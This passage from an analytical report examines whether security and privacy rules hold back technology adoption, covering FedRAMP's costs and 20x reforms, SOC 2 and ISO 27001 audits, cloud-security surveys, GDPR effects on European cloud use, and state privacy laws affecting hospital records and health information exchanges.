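Suppliers spent some of the money on rebuilding products. Eight of the 13 suppliers said that adapting services designed for commercial customers was costly and slow. Four had to duplicate functions, such as the handling of software vulnerabilities, in separate commercial and government versions. In a review of its own record, FedRAMP (2025) wrote that its requirements had effectively forced suppliers to create government versions that were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones, and that nearly every service it authorised in fiscal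 2023 and 2024 was such a version.

### The case that FedRAMP kept suppliers out

Delay made these costs harder to justify, because a supplier had to commit the money years before its first federal revenue, with no guarantee of approval. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, said in 2023 that the review of a new product often took 12 to 18 months, and that a significant change to an approved product took another 4 to 12 months. FedRAMP said the whole process took two to three years for a new supplier that managed to find a sponsor.

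In the 13 years to late 2024, a little more than 350 services completed the process, far fewer than the "many thousands" that FedRAMP now says it wants agencies to be able to use. Critics see this as proof that the scheme shut suppliers out, but many cloud companies have no interest in selling to the government, so the total doesn't show how many would have applied under a cheaper scheme. An official at one agency told GAO in the 2019 review that suppliers did not want to pursue FedRAMP without enough demand from federal customers.

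GAO chose its 13 suppliers from those whose services already had a FedRAMP authorisation, so all of them had found it worth the cost, and the sample excluded any firm deterred by the price. The suppliers' complaints show that the burden was real, but the number of firms it deterred could be anything from a handful to thousands.

FedRAMP's admission that it was a programme "in crisis" is some evidence of serious problems, because agencies seldom describe themselves that way. But it came from new leaders who were promoting a replacement and had every reason to make the old system look bad. Suppliers, agencies and members of Congress were complaining before those leaders arrived, so the broad picture is believable even if the details are not neutral.

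### Three changes in fiscal 2025

If cost and delay hold back adoption, reducing them should increase it. FedRAMP has tried to reduce both. In July 2024, OMB replaced the original FedRAMP policy with one that, according to FedRAMP's timeline, focuses on rapidly increasing the number of approved services. In March 2025, GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a new route to approval that relies on automated evidence.

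FedRAMP authorisations then rose from 49 in fiscal 2024 (MeriTalk, 2025) to 144 in fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, credited 20x with cutting the wait from 12–18 months to an average of five weeks, and took the record number of approvals as a sign of 20x's potential.

The breakdown in FedRAMP's review does not support that account:

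| Route | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older process | 49 | 131 | +82 |
| 20x pilot | 0 | 13 | +13 |
| Total | 49 | 144 | +95 |

The older process produced 86% of the increase. By 26 June 2025, FedRAMP had already authorised 104 services that year, at 30 days or less from submission to authorisation, and it did not expect its first 20x approvals until July (FedRAMP, 2025). The pilot approvals were also limited to low-impact services and lasted only 12 months.

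Most of the rise came from clearing a backlog. The joint board had shut down for nearly a year, final reviews were taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and almost 90 services were waiting when fiscal 2025 began. In December 2024 FedRAMP assigned nearly all its staff to the backlog. If it approved every waiting service, they would account for about two-thirds of the 131. Because that backlog can be cleared only once, the year's total is a poor guide to how many services FedRAMP can approve in a normal year.

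Review also became faster, partly because FedRAMP's governing board allowed reviewers to check that agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate all risk themselves. This probably saved a great deal of time. It also made the requirement less strict in the same year that waits became shorter, so any effect on adoption would reflect both changes.

Only the final review has shortened from over a year to about five weeks. A supplier facing a path of two to three years would still need roughly one to two years to prepare, find a sponsor and complete the assessment. On the sponsored route, the sponsor signs its own authorisation before the final review starts, so a service in the queue could already have had a federal customer. The delay mainly held up reuse by other agencies.

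For this reason, reuse is a better measure of any effect on adoption than the number of approvals. FedRAMP counted 350 new reuse authorisations in fiscal 2025, more than the combined first approvals and reuse authorisations that the 24 large agencies added in an average year between 2017 and 2023. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figures are net increases, while the 350 may cover more agencies and may not subtract expired approvals. It is consistent with agencies having waited for services that they then adopted.

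A better study could use the queue to compare how quickly agencies adopted services that FedRAMP cleared early in fiscal 2025 with how quickly they adopted similar services cleared late that year. The comparison would be fair only if the order of clearance were unrelated to demand. There is reason to doubt that, because FedRAMP reported outside pressure to concentrate on a few suppliers that the joint board had left stranded.

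### Did more suppliers apply?

Applications are a more direct test of whether cost and delay had kept suppliers out. FedRAMP received 69 submissions under the older process in the first ten months of fiscal 2025, compared with 67 in all of fiscal 2023, the previous record year (FedRAMP, 2025). At that pace, the full year would have brought about 83, or 24% more than the record. Applications rose far less than approvals, which nearly tripled.

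Even this increase may have little to do with the faster reviews, because suppliers that submitted their documents in early 2025 had usually started preparing long before, when waits were longest. The 27 submissions to the 20x pilot between May and September 2025 are better evidence that a cheaper or faster route attracts some suppliers, since no one could have planned for 20x before March. But pilots also attract enthusiasts, and some of these firms might have used the older process if 20x had not existed.

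Finding a sponsor became less of an obstacle in 2026. In January, FedRAMP proposed a limited period in which suppliers that had made substantial progress under the older process could finish it without a sponsor, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. It also proposed an entry-level approval that would accept an existing security assessment as evidence for some of its criteria, a step toward the rule that critics wanted. On 31 August it opened the main 20x routes to all suppliers, also without requiring a sponsor, according to Coalfire's *FedRAMP 20x Class B and Class C Pipelines Are Open* (2026).

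In May 2026, according to its change log, FedRAMP began to call its own approval a "certification" and replaced the impact levels with classes. Class B corresponds roughly to low impact, Class C to moderate and Class D to high, while Class A is a new entry level. Agencies still issue their own authorisations. Under 20x, suppliers show that they meet measurable security outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, whereas the older process relied on written descriptions of each control.

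Few services had been certified through the new route by early November 2026. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported seven Class A certifications and one Class C certification under the full rules. The Class C certification went to the AI search company Perplexity. Another 12 services had Class B certifications from the pilots, and about 14, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, had Class C. That makes about 34 in all, a quarter of the number the older process approved in fiscal 2025 alone.

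About two months after the main 20x routes opened, nearly 100 products had begun the process, including products from Anthropic and Cisco. In April 2023, all of FedRAMP had 92 services in process. This is the best sign so far that the old requirements had kept out suppliers that wanted to join. It is not conclusive, because starting the process is much easier than finishing it and some applicants may have switched from the older route. Demand for AI was also growing rapidly, and FedRAMP had given AI services priority since August 2025, so many of these companies might have applied under any rules.

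It is also unclear whether 20x is cheaper. GAO warned in 2024 that without consistent cost data, officials would be unable to tell whether reforms had reduced the burden. FedRAMP consulted on the reporting of assessment costs only in January 2026, after the first pilot had ended, so there is no good baseline for comparison. Any saving may come partly from less testing. In its recap of the second pilot, FedRAMP noted that assessors were unsure how deep and broad their tests should be, so what a supplier pays depends partly on how strict its assessor is.

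Agencies can also reduce the supplier's risk without changing the assessment. In July 2026, VA clarified that suppliers do not need an existing certification to win a cloud contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). A supplier can therefore secure a customer before spending a million dollars or more on approval. The clarification suggests that some suppliers or contracting officers had thought the requirement was stricter than it was, a mistake that would keep firms out as effectively as a real rule.

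It is harder to establish how much agencies use the newly approved services. FedRAMP said in November 2026 that products from the 20x pilots had "already seen wide-scale usage across government", but that it lacked the data to show this. Four months earlier, it had stopped publishing counts of how often agencies reuse each approval.

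## Private security audits and business use of the cloud

Most private companies can buy a cloud service without anyone's permission, so their suppliers do not face the legal barrier that FedRAMP lifts for suppliers to government. But buyers cannot see how well a supplier protects their data, so they usually rely on an outside auditor's report, a certificate, a contract or some mix of the three.

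### What the auditors check

In the United States, the usual evidence is a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. A certified public accountant writes it after comparing the supplier's controls with the accountants' professional body's criteria for security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data correctly), confidentiality and privacy. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the report contains a description of the supplier's system, a statement by the supplier's management that the description is fair and the controls suitable, and the accountant's opinion on both.

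A type 1 report covers the controls at one date, while a type 2 report covers at least six months, as the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice explains. For a type 1 report, the auditor might confirm that on 1 March the supplier had a procedure for closing the accounts of departing staff. For a type 2 report, the auditor might sample the staff who left over six months and check when each lost access. Type 2 reports also list the tests and their results.

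A SOC 2 audit produces a report, not a certificate, according to arc42's *SOC 2*, a reference page for software architects. A genuine report can list failed tests, and a buyer who checks only that the supplier has a report will miss them.

Firms can get a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026) describes a two-stage audit in which the auditor first reads the firm's documents and then checks whether its practices match them. The certificate usually lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. Getting one typically takes 6 to 18 months and can cost more than €50,000. A certificate may cover a whole corporation or a single office, so a buyer has to check that it covers the service on offer.

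### One purchase, from questionnaire to signature

Suppose a US hospital wants to buy online appointment booking from a supplier with forty employees that runs its software on a large provider's cloud. The hospital's security staff first send the supplier a questionnaire asking whether it encrypts patients' data, who can read the data and how quickly it would report a breach.

The supplier can give good answers whether or not they are true. For *“Unblackboxing” Decision Makers’ Interpretations of IS Certifications*, Lansing, Benlian and Sunyaev (2018) interviewed 20 people who assess cloud certificates for suppliers and customers. One customer had "great doubts" about self-assessment and thought that only an auditor's visit could create trust. Our hospital agrees and asks for a type 2 report.

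The supplier sends the audit report that its cloud provider gave it. That report covers the provider's data centres and machines, but not the supplier's own code or the employees who can look up a patient's appointments. The supplier has no report of its own, so the purchase stops.

Even if the supplier hired an auditor right away, the purchase would not restart soon, because a type 2 report needs at least six months of working controls. The hospital can wait, accept a type 1 report for now, do its own review of the supplier, or go to a competitor that already has a report. For a small contract, the competitor is probably the cheapest option. If the hospital chooses it, the supplier loses the sale for lack of a report, but the hospital still moves its bookings to the cloud.

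Suppose instead that the hospital waits and the supplier returns with a clean type 2 report. The hospital could have waived that report, but it cannot waive the next requirement, which comes from HIPAA, the US law on health data. A hospital must sign a "business associate agreement" with the supplier before using a cloud service for patients' data, as Health Data Management's *New guidance lays out HIPAA obligations for cloud computing* explains. According to the law firm Hunton, the contract must set out how the supplier may use and disclose the data, and oblige the supplier to protect them.

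The supplier needs a similar contract with its own cloud provider. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2016), this applies even if the provider stores only encrypted data and has no key. The health department has enforced the rule. JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* mentions a settlement with an organisation that had put the data of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without such a contract.

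Cloud suppliers are directly liable under HIPAA as well as under the contract, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2016) notes, but a hospital that signs with one must still understand the service and analyse its own risks. In practice the supplier would fix flaws in the software and control its own staff's access, while the hospital would decide which of its employees get accounts. Every statement in the supplier's SOC 2 report may still be correct even if two of the hospital's receptionists share a password and it leaks. A separate service-level agreement can cover matters such as availability, backups and data recovery. The hospital can start loading patients' data once both sides have signed.

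### What buyers said, and what they did

In early surveys of buyers, security looked like the main obstacle holding back the whole market. The research firm IDC asked about security in 2008, and a blog reposted its results as *IT Cloud Services User Survey, pt.2* (2008); the figure for security below comes from SupplyChainBrain. Forrester's *Security Concerns Hinder Cloud Computing Adoption* gives the results of a much larger survey from 2009. Redmond Channel Partner's *U.S. IT Pros Concerned About Cloud Security* (2010) summarises a survey published that year by ISACA, an association of IT managers and auditors. The latest ranking is in Flexera's *2026 State of the Cloud Report* (2026).

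| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2008 | 244 IT and business executives | Challenges of cloud services | Nearly 75% considered security a serious concern |
| Forrester, third quarter of 2009 | More than 2,200 IT decision-makers in five countries | Top reason for not using the cloud | Security and privacy: 49% of large firms, 51% of smaller ones |
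| ISACA, March 2010 | More than 1,800 US IT professionals | Whether risks outweigh benefits | About 45% thought they did |
| Flexera, winter 2025 | 753 cloud users and decision-makers | Main cloud challenges | Cost 85%, security 82%, software licences 78% |

In *VOTE*, a 2009 blog post, Forrester concluded from its figures that security was "a major inhibitor to growth". Only 3% of the large firms and 4% of the smaller ones were then renting servers on a pay-per-use basis. Flexera's respondents now run more than half of their computing work in the public cloud, and 76% of the very largest firms spend over $5 million a month on it. Security was the challenge these respondents cited most for a decade as they moved to the cloud, until cost overtook it four years ago.

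Today, 82% of surveyed cloud users and decision-makers still name security as a concern, a higher share than IDC found in 2008, when few firms had tried the cloud. The two surveys asked different questions, so the increase means little. But because most current users share this concern, it cannot by itself be what keeps a firm from using the cloud. People who store their data with a supplier have more reason to think about its security than people who don't.

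There are other reasons to distrust the obstacles that firms cite. A firm that names security as its main reason for avoiding the cloud may have others that would keep it away even if its security concerns were resolved. Some analysts also overinterpret survey answers. Computerwoche's *Survey casts doubt on cloud adoption* reports a 2009 survey of 300 corporations in which 47% were not considering the cloud for the coming year and 38% were undecided. The analyst combined the two groups and attributed the whole 85% to security fears, although the 38% had not ruled out the cloud.

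The word "security" can refer to very different obstacles, including doubts about whether the cloud is safe and rules that forbid its use. In IDC's 2008 ranking of executives' concerns about the cloud, security came first and such rules came near the bottom. Most of the executives were evidently already allowed to buy cloud services but hesitated anyway, so better assurance might have persuaded them.

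The firms that run these surveys have commercial interests too. Flexera sells software for controlling technology costs, and its respondents ranked cost first. HashiCorp sells tools for managing complicated cloud systems, and its respondents ranked complexity first, at 52%, with security at 49% (HashiCorp, 2025). Even in an honest survey, the choice of sample and answer options can easily determine which of two such close answers comes first.

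Security concerns may have influenced what firms moved to the cloud more than whether they moved at all. Flexera reports that most non-sensitive data had already moved there, while the share of sensitive data in the cloud has risen steadily over four years.

### How buyers read a certificate

If worry slowed some purchases, a credible audit might have sped them up. Customers interviewed by Lansing and colleagues trusted visits more than document reviews, and wanted repeated audits because cloud services change so often. One customer had asked an issuer for its criteria, found the answer "too wishy-washy" and stopped paying attention to that certificate.

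Interviewees also thought that a demanding audit was more convincing partly because it took the supplier more effort. As in Spence's model, this holds only if careless suppliers find the audit harder than careful ones do, which some customers doubted. One customer said that private auditors set fairly low requirements and were keen to see a certificate issued. Anderson makes the same complaint about the Common Criteria laboratories.

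Suppliers were blunter about their motives. One expected that it "won't be able to sell in the future without certification", because customers were under pressure to look for certified suppliers. Another would get certified only if the process was cheap and quick. Twenty interviews can show how people reason about certificates, but not how many contracts suppliers win because of them.

### Whether certification pays

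Security certificates are unusually easy to study because firms announce them, so researchers have compared firms' share prices or accounts before and after certification. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) calls a certificate a "badge" that a firm can display in public, unlike other security spending that may do more good.

The small studies found no benefit from certification. According to a review by Özmen and colleagues, Hsu, Wang and Lu (2016) compared 25 certified firms in Europe and the United States with uncertified firms in the same sectors and found no gain. Tejay and Shoraka (2011) found no significant share-price reaction among 32 US companies. Yang (2012), in *The impact of ISO27001 on organizations’ market value*, found none among 23 listed firms in Taiwan.

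Samples of this size could easily miss a real effect. If a typical firm's shares move by 3% relative to the market in the days around an announcement, the average for 25 firms has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points (3 divided by the square root of 25), so a true gain of half a percent would usually not be statistically significant. *기업의 정보보호 인증이 기업가치에 미치는 영향* (2016), a Korean study, found a gain of about that size. Deane and colleagues (2019) also found a positive reaction, using 111 announcements.

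Lu (2012) offered a second reading of the null results in *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance*, a thesis with the same title as the later article. It suggested that good security is an obligation rather than a competitive advantage. If a group of customers buys only from certified suppliers, all the suppliers who serve them will get certified, so certification gives none of them an advantage over the others, even though each would lose those customers if its certificate lapsed. Lu also noted that most certificates in the sample covered only part of the firm.

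*Information security and value creation* (Podrecca, Culot and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study, and Podrecca's doctoral thesis gives its full results. It covers 143 US-listed firms that obtained ISO 27001 certification between 2005 and 2018, about two-thirds of them in information technology. It compares each firm with an average of about seven uncertified firms that were similar in industry, size and performance two years before the certification. The table shows the median, in percentage points, of each certified firm's change minus the change at its matches. An asterisk marks a statistically significant rise.

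| Period | Return on assets | Annual sales growth |
|---|---|---|
| Third to second year before the certificate | +0.3 | −3.3 |
| Second year before to year before | +0.3 | +4.5* |
| Year before to year of the certificate | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Year of the certificate to first year after | +0.5 | −2.1 |
| First to second year after | +1.2* | +0.7 |

Profitability improved, mostly in the second year after certification. Sales growth sped up in the year before certification and did not speed up again afterwards. This counts against the idea that the certificate attracted customers, since buyers could not yet see it. A large customer may have signed on condition that the firm get certified, or the preparation itself may have improved the business. Firms that were already expanding may also have decided they could now afford an audit.

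The first row casts doubt on the comparisons with ordinary firms. It shows that sales growth at the certified firms fell by 3.3 points relative to their matches before the study period. The thesis takes the row as evidence that the comparisons are sound, because it shows no significant gain, but the reported significance levels fit tests for rises only. Since the matching made the two groups about equal in the second year before the certificate, the certified firms must have been growing faster the year before that. They may have been fast-growing firms that had one slow year, when the researchers matched them to slower firms, and then returned to normal. That recovery could account for much of the 4.5-point jump.

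Better firms may also be more likely to seek certification. Özmen and colleagues describe a study of German firms in which larger and more innovative IT service firms were more likely to hold the certificate. Passing costs well-run firms less, which makes a certificate informative to buyers but also makes its effect hard to isolate. Matching firms on size and past profit helps, but it does not account for the quality of management or whether a big customer is waiting to sign.

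Even an unbiased estimate from these studies would not show whether audits increase cloud use, because the studies measure outcomes for the supplier. If the booking company gets its audit report and wins the hospital's business from a competitor, its sales rise but overall cloud use stays the same.

### Price, speed and experience

Cloud services also attracted firms for reasons unrelated to audits. The executives in IDC's 2008 survey ranked quick and easy deployment first among the benefits and paying only for what they used second. Network Computing's *IDC Survey* (2010) reports that 78% of respondents to IDC's June 2010 survey liked pay-as-you-go pricing, although IDC's chief analyst thought that "the worries outweigh the benefits right now". These stated reasons deserve the same suspicion as stated obstacles, but they are consistent with what firms did. Infosecurity Magazine reported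 in 2009 that large companies were turning to the cloud to save money and time on developing and testing applications. That work often needs no real customer data, so a firm can start it in the cloud at little risk and without asking for an audit report.

Some of the confidence that people credit to certificates could have come from experience. A firm that tests software in the cloud for two years without a serious incident learns something about the supplier that no audit can provide, and other firms around it learn it too. The New York Times was already using Amazon's storage service at the time of those early surveys. Firms moved sensitive data to the cloud slowly, after non-sensitive data. We would expect that order if confidence grew through use, but also if suppliers collected more certificates each year, so it does not show which explanation is right.

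Not every firm needed a security certificate to do business. Özmen and colleagues looked at 97 very large information and communication technology firms in Finland in 2025 and found that only 35 held ISO 27001 certification, including 18 of the 45 in programming, consultancy and related work. Some of the others probably rely on being well known, and some may have customers who never ask for a certificate.

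Price and speed are a more likely explanation than audits for most of the growth in cloud use, because they appealed to every buyer from the start, including the many with little sensitive data to protect. Audit reports probably mattered most in purchases like the hospital's, where the buyer had a lot to lose and the supplier was unknown.

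## What privacy laws did to cloud use and electronic health records

Research on privacy laws measures how much customers use a platform, which the studies of certified suppliers do not. These laws take effect on a known date in some places and not in others, and researchers have matched those dates to records of what firms and hospitals used. These studies therefore have much better comparison groups than any available for FedRAMP or private audits. Privacy laws overlap with security requirements because they require organisations to protect personal data, but they also limit what organisations may do with the data.

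### European firms after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, requires firms that hold personal data to secure it, record how they use it, report breaches promptly, and correct or erase a person's data on request. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Small businesses have reason to worry too, since a quarter of the 1,730 fines in one public database were under €2,000.

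*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) studies the GDPR's effect using seven years of records from one of the largest cloud providers. The records show how many gigabytes each customer stored and how many hours of processor time it used each month. The study compares about 16,000 firms that used data centres only in Europe with a similar number that used them only in the United States. It leaves out firms that used both, because the GDPR covers only part of their data. It measures each European firm's change against US firms in the same industry that had used the cloud about as much before the law.

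| Change relative to US firms | Storage, first year | Storage, second year | Computing, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | −12.9% | −25.7% | −15.4% |
| Software | −11.3% | −25.3% | −15.0% |
| Services | −8.0% | −18.0% | −10.0% |
| Manufacturing | −25.9% | −40.4% | −32.2% |
| Other industries | −19.0% | −35.4% | −16.3% |

Storage and computing had followed similar paths in the two regions for two years before the law, which supports the assumption of parallel trends. After the law, the gap between the regions widened steadily. The second year ends in March 2020, so the pandemic had little time to affect the results.

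The published percentages are differences in logarithms, which slightly overstate large declines. The exact declines for all firms are about 23% for storage and 14% for computing. These declines are relative to US firms, so European firms did not necessarily delete any data. As a hypothetical example, if storage at a US firm grew from 100 units to 150, storage at a comparable European firm would have grown from 100 to about 116.

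These firms were already cloud customers, and they used the cloud less than they otherwise would have. Demirer and colleagues also found that European firms were less likely than US firms to leave the cloud after the GDPR. Customer retention figures would therefore have missed the law's large effect on the gigabytes firms used. The sample includes only firms that had used the service for a full year, starting two years before the law, so the estimates do not cover firms that the GDPR deterred from trying the cloud.

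The GDPR was partly intended to reduce storage. It requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need, so a shop that stops recording its customers' dates of birth may simply be complying. The provider's records show how much each firm stored but not what the data were, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was data that firms should not have kept and how much was data that would have been useful and harmless. Firms also cut their computing, which suggests that they did more than delete files they never opened, because unused files need no processing.

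### Did the data go somewhere else?

One provider's records cover only the data its customers keep with that provider, not what they keep with other providers or on their own machines. If European firms had moved data elsewhere, the provider would have recorded a fall in storage even if the firms were storing as much as ever in total.

To check whether firms had moved to other clouds, Demirer and colleagues used data from Aberdeen, a market research company that tracks the technology firms use. Among firms that seemed to use only this provider, storage fell by 25.8% and computing by 17.0%, almost the same as in the full sample. This check is weaker than it looks because Aberdeen correctly identified only 65% of the provider's actual customers and 63% of the firms that were not its customers, so some firms with several providers probably remained in the sample. Aberdeen's data also show that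 the provider gained ground slightly in Europe relative to the United States after 2018 while its main rivals lost ground, the opposite of what would have happened if firms had switched away from it.

Another check included only firms still using the provider two years after the law. Their storage fell by 37% and their computing by about 20%, so account closures cannot explain the result. A firm could still have kept its account and moved some of its data to a rival. The paper argues that this was unlikely because the GDPR makes it harder to spread data over several providers.

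The best evidence on whether firms moved to in-house machines comes from start-ups, which seldom own servers and would have to pay a large sum up front for them. Their results were similar to those of other firms. Google searches for "hybrid cloud", the usual term for combining the cloud with a firm's own machines, followed similar trends in the United States, Britain and Germany, though searches are a crude measure of what firms install. Prices do not explain the fall either, since what customers paid for storage did not diverge between the two regions.

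None of these checks is decisive alone, but a shift large enough to explain a fall of about a quarter would probably have shown up in at least one of them.

### What the law cost these firms

To estimate the cost, Demirer and colleagues treat data and computing as two inputs that a firm combines to produce information. They first estimate that when data become 1% more expensive relative to computing, the ratio of computing to data rises by 0.44% for software firms, 0.41% for services firms and 0.32% for manufacturers. These elasticities of substitution are low, so firms have little room to replace data with computing, which explains why both fell together.

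After the GDPR, European firms used more computing per gigabyte of data than prices and the trend at US firms would predict. The paper calculates what rise in the price of data would have had the same effect. With σ at 0.4, for example, an 8% rise in the ratio of computing to data implies that data became about 21% more expensive. The average estimate is 22.4%. This increase is implied rather than billed, and it covers everything that makes an extra gigabyte more costly to hold, including security work, requests for erasure and the risk of a fine.

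The effect on total costs is far smaller. Data make up only 23% of the cost of producing information, so that cost rose by 3.9% on average, and information is a small part of what most firms spend. For software firms, the cost of information rose by 5.3%. Information makes up about 12% of their spending, so their production costs rose by about 0.6%. The increase was 0.16% for services and 0.08% for manufacturing. Across the three industries, this comes to roughly €18 billion a year.

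These increases look too small to explain how firms behaved. For software, Demirer and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.83 between information and other inputs, taken from research on French firms. At that elasticity, a 5.3% rise in the cost of information would lead a firm to use about 4% less of it relative to its other inputs, but computing at software firms fell by 15%. The gap is even wider for manufacturers. Firms may have dropped whole projects, or the law may have made computing more expensive too. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that in the second case the true cost is higher than their estimate.

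The estimate also leaves out fixed costs, such as employing a data protection officer. Survey estimates of the full cost of compliance range from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms to $70 million for the largest. Even without fixed costs, the cost of data rose by 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and by 14% for the largest fifth. Adding fixed costs would probably widen that gap.

### Hospitals and the value of shared records

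The GDPR made data more expensive to hold. Earlier laws in some US states, which made medical data harder to share, also had a negative effect on computing in hospitals. Miller and Tucker (2009), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, studied how these laws affected the adoption of electronic medical records. An electronic medical records system is a platform because hospitals run other software on it, such as programs for ordering tests or checking doctors' decisions.

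The detail comes from a working version, Miller and Tucker (2008), which covers 2,910 hospitals up to 2005. By 2002, about half the states had privacy laws that restricted hospitals from disclosing a patient's information to outsiders without the patient's express permission. Federal privacy rules applied to hospitals in every state, so the study measures the additional effect of the state laws.

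States with these laws were larger and richer than the others, and their hospitals might have bought different systems anyway. Miller and Tucker therefore used only the differences in law that they could predict from how much each state's residents cared about privacy. They measured that concern by sign-ups to the national "Do Not Call" list, which blocks telemarketing, and by opposition to national identity cards. They estimated that privacy laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by 24%. Health Imaging's *Management Science*, a news report on the published article, gives the effect as 11% in each three-year period and 24% overall.

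The method assumes that residents' concern for privacy affects hospitals only through the law, which is doubtful. People who object to identity cards may also object to electronic medical records, and a hospital might avoid adopting them to please these people, regardless of the law. The 24% would then include some of the effect of public opinion.

Miller and Tucker also tested whether hospitals in privacy-minded states were simply slow to buy technology. They looked at hospital software that has no connection with sharing records and found no statistically significant effect of privacy laws on its adoption. This makes general slowness a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out a specific dislike of shared medical records in those states.

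The best evidence for this explanation comes from how hospitals responded to their neighbours. An electronic record saves time within one hospital, but it is more useful if the emergency room across town can read it too. In states without a privacy law, one hospital's adoption raised the chance that a neighbouring hospital would adopt by about 7%. In states with a law, the effect was tiny and not statistically significant. Hospitals in those states were also less likely to choose systems that worked easily with their neighbours'. These results are what we would expect if privacy laws made records harder to share, because a hospital would then gain less from adopting when its neighbours did.

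In 2005 only 38% of hospitals reported exchanging electronic patient data with other hospitals, so part of what the laws took away was probably the chance to share data later. The study treats every state law as equally strict. When Miller and Tucker compared stronger laws with weaker ones, the differences were in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

### Incentives combined with a consent rule

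*The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016), a later study, found that privacy rules could help as long as the state also offered incentives. It looked at health information exchanges, which are networks that let otherwise unconnected hospitals and doctors share patients' records. Some states offered these exchanges incentives, most often funding, some passed privacy rules for them, and some did both.

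The study uses data from 2004 to 2009, at six-month intervals, to estimate how different combinations of laws changed the chance that a local health care market had an exchange planned or in operation. Privacy rules without incentives reduced that chance. Among states with incentive laws, only those that also required patients' consent saw a net increase in operating exchanges.

*Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care* (Simmons, 2016), a press release from the university where three of the five authors worked, puts that net increase at 11%. States that offered incentives without a privacy rule saw no measurable gain. *Adjerid et al 2016* (Bhattacharya), a summary written for a doctoral seminar, gives larger increases for incentives with a consent rule, 23% for exchanges in operation and 47% for those in planning. Because the 11% is a net figure, the difference between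 it and the 23% may be the loss that the privacy rule caused on its own.

The study follows the same markets over time, so lasting differences between them, such as wealth, should not affect the result. It is harder to rule out the effects of other changes that happen at the same time as a law. A legislature that funds exchanges and also negotiates a consent rule may have stronger support from hospitals and patient groups than one that only funds exchanges. Exchanges in that state would then do better even if the consent rule had no effect.

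### Trust, or a settled rule?

Consent rules may help because patients trust an exchange more if it has to ask them first. Exchanges in states with both incentives and consent rules reported less concern about privacy than those elsewhere. *Uninformed Consent*, a doctoral thesis (Adjerid, 2018), concludes only that the gains "may be a result of reduced barriers to adoption" that patients' concerns had created.

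But these reports came from the exchanges, not from patients. A manager might report fewer privacy problems because patients feel safer, or because state law now makes clear what an exchange must do. Where no law covers the question, a hospital's lawyers may advise it to share as little as possible. *Opt-In Consent Policies* makes this point about two earlier national studies that linked consent laws to more participation in exchanges. Both compared states with consent laws to states without them, so the gain could have come from having a clear rule, whatever that rule required.

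Comparing opt-in and opt-out consent rules can help separate the two explanations. Under an opt-in rule, an exchange may share a patient's records only after the patient agrees. Under an opt-out rule, it may share them unless the patient objects. Both rules make clear to hospitals what the law allows, but opt-in gives patients more control. If trust is the explanation, opt-in states should do at least as well as opt-out states.

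*Opt-In Consent Policies* (2020) compares hospitals in 34 states in 2016. After adjustment for differences between hospitals, those in states where patients must opt in to record sharing were 7.8 percentage points more likely than those in opt-out states to say that complex privacy and security rules made it hard to know what they could share. The study found no detectable difference in how much hospitals shared, but it could measure this only for hospitals that had already met a federal standard for exchanging records. It therefore probably missed any hospitals that opt-in rules had discouraged from sharing at all. The paper also cites evidence that more than 95% of patients take part under opt-out rules, compared with only 19% under opt-in rules.

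In *The Role of State Policy in Fostering Health Information Exchange*, Bronsoler, Doyle and colleagues (2023) scored 2,252 hospitals from 2009 to 2015 on how many of five kinds of record, such as laboratory results, they could share with hospitals outside their own group. The average score rose by 51 points on a 100-point scale. It rose by a further 9 points where a state made its data protection rules one step less costly on the study's scale, and by a further 8 points where a state adopted an opt-out rule. The paper reports these further gains as 18% and 16%, which are percentages of the 51-point average rise.

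Bronsoler and colleagues call their work descriptive. They say it shows cause and effect only under the strong assumption that nothing else linked to the new laws also changed how much data hospitals shared. Still, their results count against the idea that stricter consent rules build enough trust to offset any sharing they discourage.

The evidence for legal clarity is not strong either. *Opt-In Consent Policies* also compares both kinds of rule with laws that were ambiguous or merely called participation voluntary. Hospitals under clear rules were no less likely to report legal difficulties than hospitals under vague ones. Consent rules may have helped by reducing objections from the patient groups and hospital boards that had to agree before an exchange could open. This would fit a rise in the number of exchanges without a rise in the number of patients who join, but it is a guess that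 none of these studies tests.

A consent form may increase patients' trust without making their records any safer. In experiments for the same thesis, Adjerid found that small changes in how a privacy notice or a set of choices was presented could alter or cancel its effect on what people disclosed.

### Who paid, and for what

The hospitals in Miller and Tucker's study and the European cloud customers paid the cost of complying with the law themselves, and both did less of what the law made expensive. In the states where exchanges multiplied, public incentives covered some of the cost. Who paid probably explains more of the contrast between the studies than trust does.

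Later research also suggests that money affects whether providers share records. In the study by Bronsoler and colleagues, sharing scores rose by a further 10 points in states that let exchanges charge their members, and by a further 6 in states that let exchanges seek public and private funds. Mello and colleagues (2018) concluded that when hospitals and doctors blame the law for not sharing records, their reasons are probably mainly economic. Sharing records makes it easier for a hospital's patients to go to a competitor, so the hospital may be reluctant regardless of the law. In that case, lower costs or larger payments would increase sharing more than another change in the rules.

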